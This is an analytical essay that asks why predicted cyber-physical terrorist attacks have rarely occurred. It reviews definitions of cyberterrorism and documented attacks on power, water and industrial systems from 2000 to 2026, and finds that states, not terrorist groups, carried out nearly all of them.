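# Why Predicted Cyber-Physical Terror Attacks Have Mostly Not Happened

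## What was predicted, and which incidents count

A cyber-physical attack uses computers or networks to change what a physical machine or process does, such as stopping a pump, opening a breaker or braking a car. Most hackers, by contrast, only want to steal, alter or lock up data. Since the 1990s, officials, security companies and some academics have warned that terrorists would use cyber-physical attacks to injure and kill people by blacking out cities, poisoning drinking water, crashing cars or tampering with heart implants. Academics commonly define a terrorist attack as violence by a non-state actor, meant to frighten or coerce people beyond its direct victims for a political, religious or social aim.

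Cyber-physical attacks do happen, and attacks on the controllers of water and power systems became much more common in 2026. But states, criminals and a few individuals with grudges have carried out nearly all the publicly known attacks. Many of the most alarming examples are hacks that researchers demonstrated under controlled conditions, with no victim.

How wrong the warnings were depends a good deal on what counts as "cyberterrorism". The same set of events can include thousands of cases if the term covers every website that a jihadist sympathiser has defaced, but none or almost none if it covers only attacks in which terrorists hurt people through a hacked machine.

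### How a computer comes to move a pump

A pump that fills a water tower can be run by a simple control loop. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller, usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment. The controller compares the reading with two limits set by an engineer, say three metres and five. If the level is below three metres, the controller signals the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, to start the pump. Here the actuator is the switch that powers the pump's motor. If the level is above five metres, the controller signals the switch to cut the power. The loop repeats with each new reading.

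An operator watches this on a screen, perhaps many kilometres away, and can change the marks or run the pump by hand. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023). Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers.

Many dangerous processes also have a safety system, separate equipment that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. It has its own sensors and logic, and engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in one does not disable the other. According to NIST, chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have such systems. A water pump may have only a pressure switch that cuts the motor.

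Breaking into the water company's office computers lets an intruder read its email but doesn't affect the pump. To change the water level, the intruder has to reach the controller or the operator's screen. Whether anyone is then harmed depends on what the operator notices, whether the safety equipment trips and where the water goes. A car's brakes and an insulin pump work on similar loops, but a malfunction in either can injure someone directly. NIST also explains that concern grew because operational technology, which used to be isolated and run on specialised hardware, gradually adopted the ordinary computers and network connections used in offices.

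### From "electronic Pearl Harbor" to the years after 2001

In 1991 a report for the US National Academy of Sciences warned that tomorrow's terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". The origin of the slogan for this fear, "electronic Pearl Harbor", is disputed. A profile in the *Journal of Information Warfare* credits the security writer Winn Schwartau's testimony to Congress in 1991. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* cites a reporter's search that found no public use before June 1996, when CIA director John Deutch warned of such attacks on American information systems. That date is probably too late, because Jim Lewis, a technology official in the Clinton administration, recalled at a security conference covered by OODA Loop that he first saw "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995.

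*An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a sceptical 1998 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, summarised the predicted scenario as nationwide blackouts, a looted treasury, dead telephones and emergency services that did not respond. The government's main evidence was Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which about 35 government hackers attacked military networks. A senior Pentagon official said afterwards that the team had not been allowed to take down the power system but had proved that it knew how. The article objected that the Pentagon had never published the proof.

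It also disputed an often-repeated figure of 250,000 intrusions into Defense Department computers in 1995. The department had received about 500 reports, and its analysts multiplied that number by 500 because they assumed that people reported only 0.2 percent of intrusions.

Even people who used the slogan had reservations about it. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, said in a speech on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor that the phrase was useful for getting people's attention but the threat differed from the 1941 attack in important ways (Clarke (1998), an unofficial transcript). Two years later, Nextgov's *Are cyberterrorists for real?* (2000) reported that he wondered whether "information warfare" might be a better term than "cyberterrorism". Researchers at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, wrote in 2000 that it was unclear whether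 or how terrorists could do violence through the internet.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 pushed such doubts aside for a while. *Cyberterrorism* (Weimann 2004), a report for the United States Institute of Peace, collected warnings and surveys from the years that followed. Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, said in April 2003 that terrorists did not necessarily need explosives to shut down a power grid. In a survey of 725 American cities that year, officials put cyberterrorism alongside biological and chemical weapons at the top of their fears. Pew found that 49 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried about attacks through the networks that connect home computers and power utilities. As late as 2012, Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", with derailed trains, contaminated water and a dead power grid. He named hostile states as well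 as extremist groups as possible attackers, so his warning was not only a prediction of terrorism.

Cars and medical devices joined the list of predicted targets as manufacturers put computers and radios into them. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who shaped much of this debate, had already suggested remote-surgery robots as a target in *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism* (2000). In 2011, she cited laboratory work on pacemakers, insulin pumps and car brakes in the Social Science Research Council's *Whither Cyber Terror?*. In *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?* (2018), the terrorism researcher Maura Conway imagined attackers hijacking many internet-connected cars at once, and thought that networked healthcare might offer terrorists the easiest route to physical harm. She noted that doctors had modified the heart implant of Dick Cheney, the former US vice president,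 for fear of an attack.

### What Denning's definition requires

Most of the scholarly argument starts from the definition Denning gave a committee of the House of Representatives in May 2000. She defined cyberterrorism as unlawful attacks, or threats of attack, against computers, networks and the information in them, made to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. To qualify, an attack should also result in violence against persons or property, or at least do enough harm to generate fear. Her examples were deaths, explosions, plane crashes, water contamination and severe economic loss. Attacks that are "mainly a costly nuisance" do not qualify. She told the committee that, to the best of her knowledge, no attack had yet led to violence or injury to persons.

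The threshold is ambiguous, because "enough harm to generate fear" could cover the destruction of data with no physical effect. Denning later moved toward including such acts. Her 2006 definition, which Conway quotes in *Communications of the ACM*'s *Against Cyberterrorism*, limits the term to non-state actors and describes cyberterrorists as destroying or disrupting "digital property" rather than attacking people or physical things. Other scholars argue that calling an act without physical violence terrorism is a contradiction, or at least dilutes the term. *Cyberterrorism*, by Whiting, Macdonald and Jarvis, draws a related distinction between definitions based on an act's effects and definitions based on the intent behind it.

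Some definitions are far broader than either of Denning's. Conway's 2018 chapter cites Sarah Gordon and Richard Ford, whose approach would count the 11 September hijackers' online purchase of airline tickets as cyberterrorism. She also reports that someone in India filed a police complaint under the cyberterrorism law against a butcher who had posted a video of a cow's slaughter. Cyberterrorism happens every day under definitions this broad, but Conway concluded that it had never happened under Denning's.

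The two best-known reviews of the evidence also found no cases of cyberterrorism. Weimann wrote in December 2004 that nobody had recorded an instance of real cyberterrorism, and that the damaging attacks came mostly from disgruntled insiders and thrill-seeking amateurs. Conway's *What is Cyberterrorism and How Real is the Threat?* reviewed the academic literature from 1996 to 2009 and found no case under a narrow definition. She concluded that an attack of that kind was unlikely soon, though not impossible.

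A count of zero depends on what qualifies as an attack, though, and some of the criteria were odd. Weimann mentions that the security company Symantec also reported no cyberterrorist attacks. But Symantec included only attacks that originated in countries on the State Department's terrorism list, so a bombing by hackers in Hamburg would not have counted.

Researchers disagree about whether a cyberterrorist attack has ever taken place. *Cyberterrorism* (Macdonald, Jarvis and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 survey of academics in which 64.7 percent of the 116 who answered this question said yes and 34.5 percent said no. In a similar survey five years earlier, 49 percent said yes and 49 percent said no.

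Respondents' most common example was Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, followed by attacks on Ukraine and the WannaCry ransomware. Experts generally attribute all three to states. Those who answered no gave reasons such as the lack of a political motive, violence, or a non-state perpetrator.

In the same survey, all 123 people who answered a question on the elements of cyberterrorism chose a political or ideological motive, and 82 percent chose digital means or a digital target. Only half chose violence against people or property, and only a third chose non-state perpetrators. When given scenarios, about 81 percent called it cyberterrorism if a terrorist group caused a mid-air collision by interfering with air traffic control. Nearly as many, 77 percent, said the same of a hack that threw a stock exchange and the national economy into chaos without physically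 harming anyone. The figure fell to 29 percent when the group did the same economic damage with a bomb in the exchange's computer room. So most of these researchers gave more weight to digital means of attack than to physical violence. In a later article on the results, *Cyberterrorism Today?*, Macdonald, Jarvis and Lavis (2022) saw opinion converging on the core characteristics, with conceptual disagreement continuing.

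### A rule with four tests

The warnings that concern us here were about people dying, so a rule for checking them should be stricter than the majority of that survey. An incident counts as a terrorist cyber-physical attack if it passes four tests:

- Actor: the attacker is not a state and does not work for one.
- Aim: the attacker wants to frighten or coerce a wider audience for a political, religious or social end.
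- Means: the attacker gets the effect by breaking into a computer or network.
- Effect: the intrusion causes physical harm, meaning death, injury, or damage to property or the environment.

This doesn't settle what "cyberterrorism" should mean. Anyone who considers wiping a bank's records terrorism can list such attacks separately. The hard cases show how each test affects which incidents count.

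The sewage spills at Maroochy, a shire on the coast of Queensland, Australia, are the most cited of these incidents. Vitek Boden had worked for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the shire's radio-controlled sewage system. He resigned in December 1999, though accounts often describe a sacked employee taking revenge, and the council then refused him a job. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that over the following months he drove around the district on at least 46 occasions with stolen radio equipment and a computer, sending commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life.

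Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the council's costs at 176,000 Australian dollars and the contractor's at more than 500,000. Engineers were not sure until mid-March 2000 that a person was causing the faults. The summary of the case at the Queensland Court of Appeal (2002) lists a two-year sentence and, among other offences, 26 counts of using a restricted computer with intent to cause detriment or damage.

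Boden passes the tests of actor, means and effect. He fails on aim, since he was settling a score and made no demand of the public. (The case is also a warning about secondary sources. Weimann's otherwise careful report has the spill happening in April 2002, over the internet, and involving a million gallons. It happened in 2000, by radio, and the amount was about 211,000 gallons.)

The 2024 pager attack fails two tests, because a state carried it out and the weapon was a bomb with a radio trigger. On 17 September thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded within minutes of one another, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. The attack was very close to what people feared from implants, since a remote signal made a small networked device on a person's body lethal. But Israel had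 hidden explosive in the devices before Hezbollah received them, and no intruder could have made an ordinary pager explode like that by sending it a message.

Hospital ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until it pays, does not meet the test of aim because the criminals want money. Its effect is harder to classify. Staff lose access to records, and ambulances go elsewhere. Where investigators have linked a death to such an attack, the harm came from delayed treatment rather than from attackers using equipment to injure the patient. It seems best to record such harm separately, as indirect.

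Hackers tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard are hard to classify for a different reason. The Guard is a branch of Iran's armed forces, but the United States has also listed it as a foreign terrorist organisation since April 2019. The hackers whom American agencies linked to intrusions at water utilities in 2023 were therefore terrorists according to the legal list, but not if terrorists must be "non-state" in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense is better for this purpose because the forecasts were about small groups without a government's money, staff or protection. The American listing does not take that support away from the Guard's hackers.

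Stuxnet and a 2008 attack on Polish trams also help show what the tests do. According to Denning's 2011 essay, the attack derailed four trams and injured a dozen passengers.

| Incident | Non-state actor | Political aim | Computer intrusion | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Yes | No, a grudge | Yes | Yes |
| Polish trams, 2008 | Yes | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | No, a state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
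| Hezbollah pagers, 2024 | No, Israel | Yes | No, hidden explosive | Yes |
| Hospital ransomware | Usually | No, money | Yes | Indirect |
| Revolutionary Guard hackers, 2023 | No, unless the US list decides | Yes | Yes | Disruption, no known injury |

None of the six passes all four tests. Loosening one test at a time gives very different results depending on the test.

Dropping the aim test adds Maroochy and the trams, as well as hospital ransomware if indirect harm counts. Dropping the actor test adds Stuxnet and other state sabotage, but not the pagers, because they relied on an explosive. Either way, the count stays small enough that events can be read about and argued over individually. The added cases show that people can do damage through a computer, and roughly who can do it.

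Dropping the effect test would raise the count from zero to thousands, but hardly any of the added cases would bear on whether terrorists can kill people by hacking. In early 2006, after a Danish newspaper printed cartoons of the Prophet Mohammed, Islamic hackers defaced thousands of Danish websites. Denning's essay treats this as well below the threshold of terrorism, but each of those sites could then be a case, as could the hijacking of the US Central Command's Twitter account in 2015 by Islamic State or its supporters. Dropping the means test is just as unhelpful, because every terrorist bombing would then qualify. Lewis, speaking some years after he first heard of a digital Pearl Harbor, counted more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks in that time and no big headlines about cyberterrorism.

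Which version of the rule to use depends on the forecast. Ridge spoke of terrorists, so all four tests apply to his forecast. Panetta spoke of states too, so it would be unfair to judge his by a rule that excludes state sabotage.

### Where the incidents are written down

An incident record lists publicly known real attacks, with the actor, means and effect of each. No single database provides such a record for terrorist cyber-physical attacks, because the existing ones were built for other purposes.

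The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland covers attacks since 1970 by non-state actors with a political, economic, religious or social goal. Its criteria define actor and aim well, but its attack categories, such as bombing, armed assault and hijacking, include none for computer intrusion. It also leaves out attacks by states and by people with private grudges, so it excludes Stuxnet and Maroochy.

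The Cyber Operations Tracker of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, covers only state-sponsored operations, so it omits independent terrorists. The list of significant cyber incidents at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, includes both kinds of attacker, but concentrates on attacks on government agencies and defence and technology companies, and on crimes with losses above a million dollars. Much of the list is espionage, and a small attack on a rural pumping station could easily be left out.

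The Repository of Industrial Security Incidents is the closest in subject because it covers industrial control systems, but it mixes accidents with attacks, relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and has been out of date since the mid-2010s.

*A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) found no comprehensive public compilation for water either. The review, by a committee of engineers, covers a selection of malicious incidents that had been disclosed and documented. That selection would have missed any attack that a utility mistook for a faulty pump, as Maroochy's engineers at first did.

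## Attacks on power, water and industry, 2010 to 2026

No suitable database covers attacks on fixed infrastructure, so this section relies on individual cases. The table lists the best-documented attacks since 2010, plus one reported attack that probably never happened. The "suspected actor" is whoever governments or security researchers have blamed, and the strength of their evidence varies widely.

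| Date | Place | Suspected actor | Physical effect | Duration | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found June 2010 | Natanz, Iran | United States and Israel | About 1,000 centrifuges damaged | Months | None known |
| Reported 2014 | Steel mill, Germany | Unknown | Heavy damage around a blast furnace | Not published | None reported |
| December 2015 | Western and central Ukraine | Russian military intelligence | About 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours | None reported |
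| February 2021 | Oldsmar, Florida | Probably nobody | Chemical dose raised, then put back | Minutes | None |
| June 2022 | Khuzestan, Iran | Group linked to Israel | Spilled molten steel and a fire | Disputed | None reported |
| November 2023 | Aliquippa, Pennsylvania | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Pumping station switched to manual | Supply not interrupted | None |
| Late 2023 | County Mayo, Ireland | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | About 180 homes without water | Two days | None reported |
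| January 2024 | Lviv, Ukraine | Russia | Over 600 apartment buildings without heat | Almost two days | None reported |
| April 2025 | Bremanger, Norway | Pro-Russian hackers | Dam valve opened | Four hours | None |
| December 2025 | Over 30 energy sites, Poland | Russia | Control equipment wrecked | Power and heat not interrupted | None |
| July 2026 | Water systems in at least 12 US states | Iran | Lockouts, lost pressure, some flooding | Mostly hours, some longer | None known |
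| July 2026 | Small generator, Britain | Iran | Shutdown | Four days | None reported |

### Stuxnet and a German blast furnace

In June 2010 a small antivirus company in Belarus found the Stuxnet malware on a customer's computer in Iran. Stuxnet's makers had built it for one target, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the malware had to travel on USB sticks and engineers' computers. On most machines it did no damage. On the controllers that ran the centrifuges, it changed the speed of the motors for short periods, weeks apart. Meanwhile it showed the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier, so the staff could not see why the centrifuges were failing.

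Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the start of 2010, according to inspectors' counts, which are the basis for estimates of Stuxnet's damage. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judged that Stuxnet was the likely cause, though Iran's centrifuges also often broke for ordinary reasons. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused trouble in a limited number of centrifuges. Iran's production of enriched uranium still rose that year. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had made Stuxnet together, which neither government has acknowledged.

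Much less is known about the second case, which Germany's federal office for information security described in a few lines of its annual report for 2014. Attackers used deceptive emails to get into a steel company's office network and moved from there to the production network. Control components began to fail, until staff could no longer shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered "massive" damage. The office judged that the attackers understood both industrial processes and computers.

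The report did not identify the mill, the date or the culprit. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the intruders meant to wreck the furnace or were spies who damaged it by accident. The case shows that an intrusion that starts in an office network can end in physical damage, but it can't be counted for or against any type of attacker.

### How Ukraine got its power back

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, dispatchers at a Ukrainian electricity company watched the pointers on their screens move by themselves and open one circuit breaker after another. The same thing happened at two other regional companies within about half an hour. Dozens of substations went offline, and about 225,000 customers lost power.

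The attackers had prepared for at least six months, starting with infected email attachments. To slow recovery, they wiped computers, cut backup power to control rooms, flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't get through, and ruined the devices that let dispatchers reach the substations remotely.

The companies could still restore power without the computers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and every area had power again within one to six hours. Two months later, however, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff were still operating some of the breakers by hand. Analysts who studied the attack warned that American utilities, which rely more on automation, might have found manual recovery harder.

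In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the 2015 blackout and other attacks, including one that cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. The 2015 blackout cut off more customers than any other that hackers are publicly known to have caused. The state behind it had months to prepare and was already fighting a war in Ukraine.

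### Oldsmar, where probably nobody broke in

In February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, told reporters that a hacker had tried to poison the town of Oldsmar. An operator at the water plant had seen the pointer move across the screen and the dose of sodium hydroxide, or lye, rise to more than a hundred times its normal level. The operator immediately restored the normal dose. Officials said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes, and that other checks would have caught the change first.

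For two years the Oldsmar incident was the standard example of an attempted mass poisoning by computer. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager at the time, told a conference that it had been a "non-event" and that an employee had probably changed the dose by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

Officials at Oldsmar seem to have mistaken human error for an attack, the reverse of Maroochy in 2000, where engineers mistook an attack for a string of faults. A press conference spread the claim before anyone could check it. The tally below therefore leaves Oldsmar out, though many lists still count it as an attempted poisoning.

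### Steel, water and heat, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow posted what looked like security-camera footage from the Khuzestan Steel Company in south-western Iran. In it, workers leave the floor, and later a vessel spills molten steel and starts a fire. The group said it had attacked three Iranian steelmakers and had taken care to protect innocent people.

The company's chief executive, however, said the attack failed because a power cut had already stopped production. The video makes it hard to believe that nothing happened, but it is still unclear how much the fire destroyed and how long the plant stood idle. Predatory Sparrow presents itself as a group of activists, but many researchers link it to Israel. When Israeli journalists hinted at their country's involvement, Israel's defence minister ordered an inquiry into leaks. If the researchers are right,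 a state carried out the attack under a false name, which would also help explain the care taken to avoid casualties.

CyberAv3ngers, a group with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, chose its victims by the brand of their equipment. In November 2023, soon after Israel invaded Gaza, it broke into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. At a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, it replaced the display with an anti-Israel message. Workers switched to manual control and the water kept flowing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), the group hit the same make of controller in the United States, Britain, Israel and Ireland.

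The Irish attack did more harm than the American one but got much less attention. It hit a small rural water scheme in County Mayo that used the same kind of controller, and left about 180 homes without water for two days. American agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices worldwide, 34 of them at US water utilities. Most of these intrusions did little more than change a screen display, but they could still cut off a village's water if its supply relied on one controller with no spare.

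In January 2024, with temperatures below freezing, attackers made controllers at a heating company in Lviv, western Ukraine, report false temperatures. The system then sent cold water to the radiators of more than 600 apartment buildings, and restoring the heat took almost two days. Dragos, an American industrial cybersecurity company, published the case that July and found signs that the intruders had first entered the network about nine months before the attack. Dragos did not name a culprit, and suspicion of Russia is a reasonable inference from the war.

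The attack on a Norwegian dam was the mildest of these cases and the most like terrorism. On 7 April 2025 someone opened a valve at the dam, in Bremanger on the west coast, and it stayed fully open for four hours before staff noticed. It released about 500 extra litres a second into a river bed that can carry 20,000, so nothing flooded. A video of the control screen then appeared on Telegram with the mark of a pro-Russian group.

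In August Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's security service, blamed pro-Russian hackers and said that such operations aim to cause fear and chaos among the population. That is nearly the definition of a terrorist's aim. The attack fails the test of effect because it harmed no one and damaged nothing. It is unclear whether the hackers worked for the Russian state.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, published a detailed account a month later and compared the attackers' purpose to arson.

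The attackers reached the equipment that links each wind and solar farm to the grid and wrecked its software, some of it beyond repair. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing. At the heating plant, the intruders had been stealing information for months. When they tried to wipe its computers, security software blocked them, and the heat stayed on.

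Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree on which service they came from. ESET, a Slovak security company, and Dragos pointed to the military intelligence hackers behind the Ukrainian blackouts, while CERT Polska found a better match with a group that Western governments tie to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Either way, a capable state attacked dozens of energy sites at once in midwinter without causing a blackout. If the attack on the heating plant had worked, hundreds of thousands of people might have lost their heating, which could have made it the most dangerous incident in the table.

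### American water systems, 2026

The largest campaign in the record began during the war with Iran. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and intrusions at American water and energy sites followed within weeks. On 7 April the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency, issued a joint warning about hackers affiliated with Iran. According to EPA (2026), organisations in several sectors had reported wiped configurations, tampering with sensors and disrupted operator screens, and some had lost money as a result.

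The agencies updated the warning on 22 July, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. They added that Iranian hackers had altered the logic of some controllers so that a process could become unsafe without setting off an alarm. "Operators see normal displays", Kurt Gaudette of Dragos said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). Stuxnet had used the same idea sixteen years earlier, but this time the equipment was at ordinary utilities, and much of it was reachable from the open internet.

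The attacks reached Minnesota four days later. Early on Monday 27 July, staff in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, found their water plant stopped. Attackers had disabled the controls for the well and the treatment plant. The city drew on its water tower and asked residents to use less water for a few hours. Nate George, the mayor, said that workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. According to officials cited in WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*, the attack caused no physical damage and did not affect water quality.

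Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, lost its connections to the devices that track water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms. Crews kept the system running without them, and the connections were back by Tuesday afternoon. Maple Plain, a smaller city nearby, declared a brief state of emergency.

Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Strike Minnesota Water Utilities, One Plant Briefly Offline*, reported that Minnesota's technology agency counted more than 30 community water systems as "impacted" on 26 and 27 July. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, explained that the agency applied that label to a system once investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology. People in far fewer places had to change how they used water.

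On 30 July the FBI and the EPA announced that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers had changed passwords and network addresses on controllers, which locked out the operators and cut the devices off. The agencies' *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. The pressure inside a pipe keeps dirty groundwater out, so when it drops, a utility may tell customers to boil their water even if no test has found contamination.

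The same notice explains why similar intrusions had different results. A utility can keep supplying water when a controller that only monitors a tank fails, but supply is interrupted when a pump's controller fails unless staff can run the pump by hand. Contractors often set up many utilities' systems in the same way, so an attacker who found a weakness at one could exploit it at others. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several of its sites, the more dangerous kind of tampering described in the July warning.

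CISA (2026) confirmed on 30 July that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". In Georgia, the Clayton County Water Authority, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pumping station failed overnight, and Columbus Water Works detected an intrusion that did not affect drinking water. ABC13 Houston's *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran* (2026) reported that two New Jersey utilities could no longer monitor their automated systems and switched to manual control without interrupting supply. Nobody appeared to have fallen ill.

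By 5 August at least a dozen states had reported attacks, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. CISA later confirmed the figure, and SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) lists six of the states: Minnesota, Michigan, South Dakota, Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama.

The best-known number came with guidance that CISA published on 21 August (date from Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). The agency had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July. The target was typically a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. Several headlines equated "systems" with utilities, but the two may not be the same. CISA added that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

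That assessment seems at odds with the boil-water notices, and Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, took the attacks more seriously. He told NPR in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that he couldn't recall so many targets being hit at once with an effect on operations. The two judgements are compatible, because no earlier campaign on record disrupted physical equipment at so many separate utilities, but the harm at each one was about what a burst main or a failed pump might cause.

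Most accounts agree that the attackers got in easily. An analyst at WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, described the tactics as unsophisticated and the passwords as often weak or missing. ABC's sources pointed instead to a flaw in widely used utility software, but the federal agencies emphasized exposed devices and poor passwords, and advised taking the controllers off the internet. Few utilities were watching for such threats, and only about 420 of the roughly 151,000 American water systems take part in WaterISAC.

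### Who attacked the water systems

American intelligence agencies assessed within days that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks. Joe Slowik, a threat researcher at the company Dataminr, went further and named the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, thought it right to assume Iran was responsible until someone proved otherwise.

Officials were more cautious about attribution. The FBI and Minnesota had not publicly named a culprit when MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* appeared. State investigators noted similarities in timing and technology but had not established that one attacker was behind every incident. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* noted that CISA did not name an actor with its August count either. Officials also considered whether another state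 might have imitated Iran's methods to influence what Washington did next.

Politics made it even less clear who was responsible. President Trump blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" officials and said that Iran had bigger problems. Tim Walz, the state's Democratic governor, replied that Trump knew exactly who was to blame. Neither man offered evidence, and both had reasons to prefer their own version.

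NPR reported in August that neither the Iranian government nor CyberAv3ngers had taken credit for the attacks. But Nikita Shah, in CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, wrote that CyberAv3ngers had claimed them as a warning and as retaliation. Shah observed that Iranian hackers routinely exaggerate what they have done, so a claim from them is weak evidence. The group's earlier targeting of the same kind of equipment is stronger evidence that it was responsible. Shah doubted that Iran's leaders had ordered the attacks. With the country's communications damaged and its leadership divided, middle-ranking officers might have acted on their own.

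The main finding since September came on 30 November in *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), an analysis of the group's campaign against internet-exposed industrial systems by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months assembling rented servers and loading them with commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). It targeted water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The group had mostly defaced screens in 2023, but by 2026 it could change the logic of controllers and falsify the values that operators saw.

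This complicates Shah's description of the attacks as opportunistic and poorly planned. The victims may well have been whoever had left a door open, but the attackers had prepared for a long time to make use of open doors. It also strengthens the case against CyberAv3ngers, though it stops short of an official finding on who locked out the operators in Minnesota. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) notes that Unit 42 did not report that any water had become unsafe. (Separately, US agencies warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common type of controller.)

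### The British generator

A British power plant went offline for four days in July 2026, at about the time of the American attacks. The public learned of it only on 22 August, when the Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran were responsible. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name the site (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The shutdown did not noticeably affect the country's electricity supply.

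The minister confirmed the incident but not the culprit, so the link to Iran depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that he had "medium confidence" that the same actor was behind the British and American attacks, which gives the link some support. He also pointed out that nobody had published the type of plant or the devices involved, so it is unclear whether the attackers damaged equipment or the owners kept the plant shut while they checked it. Four days is a long time for a cyber attack to stop a power plant, but a national grid can easily absorb the loss of a small one.

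### A tally by type of actor

The table at the start has eleven entries, not counting Oldsmar. The whole American wave of July 2026 is one entry and the Polish attacks are another, but Aliquippa and County Mayo are separate entries because their effects differed so much.

| Type of actor | Incidents | Deaths reported | Physical effects lasting more than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, and groups tied to or suspected of working for them | 9 | 0 | 4: Natanz, County Mayo, Lviv, the British generator |
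| Hackers who support a state, with no proven tie | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | Probably 1, the German mill |
| Criminals seeking money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrorist groups | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The base rate, or the number of incidents per year, depends on what counts as one incident. If each water system counted separately, July 2026 alone would have more incidents than the whole period before it. The duration column counts only the time that a machine or a service was out of action. If it also counted the time spent on repairs and manual operation, Ukraine in 2015, Poland and some of the American utilities would join the list. Households never lost water, heat or power for more than about two days in any of these cases. Arson and rifle attacks have caused longer blackouts.

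The count includes no attacks by criminals. Ransomware gangs often stop physical operations, but usually indirectly. When a gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the company itself shut its fuel pipeline, which supplies much of the American east coast, for several days. Drivers queued for petrol, but the gang had not tampered with the pipeline's equipment. Such cases, like the hospital attacks, are indirect harm. They are far more common than sabotage, and if the count included them, criminals would account for most incidents.

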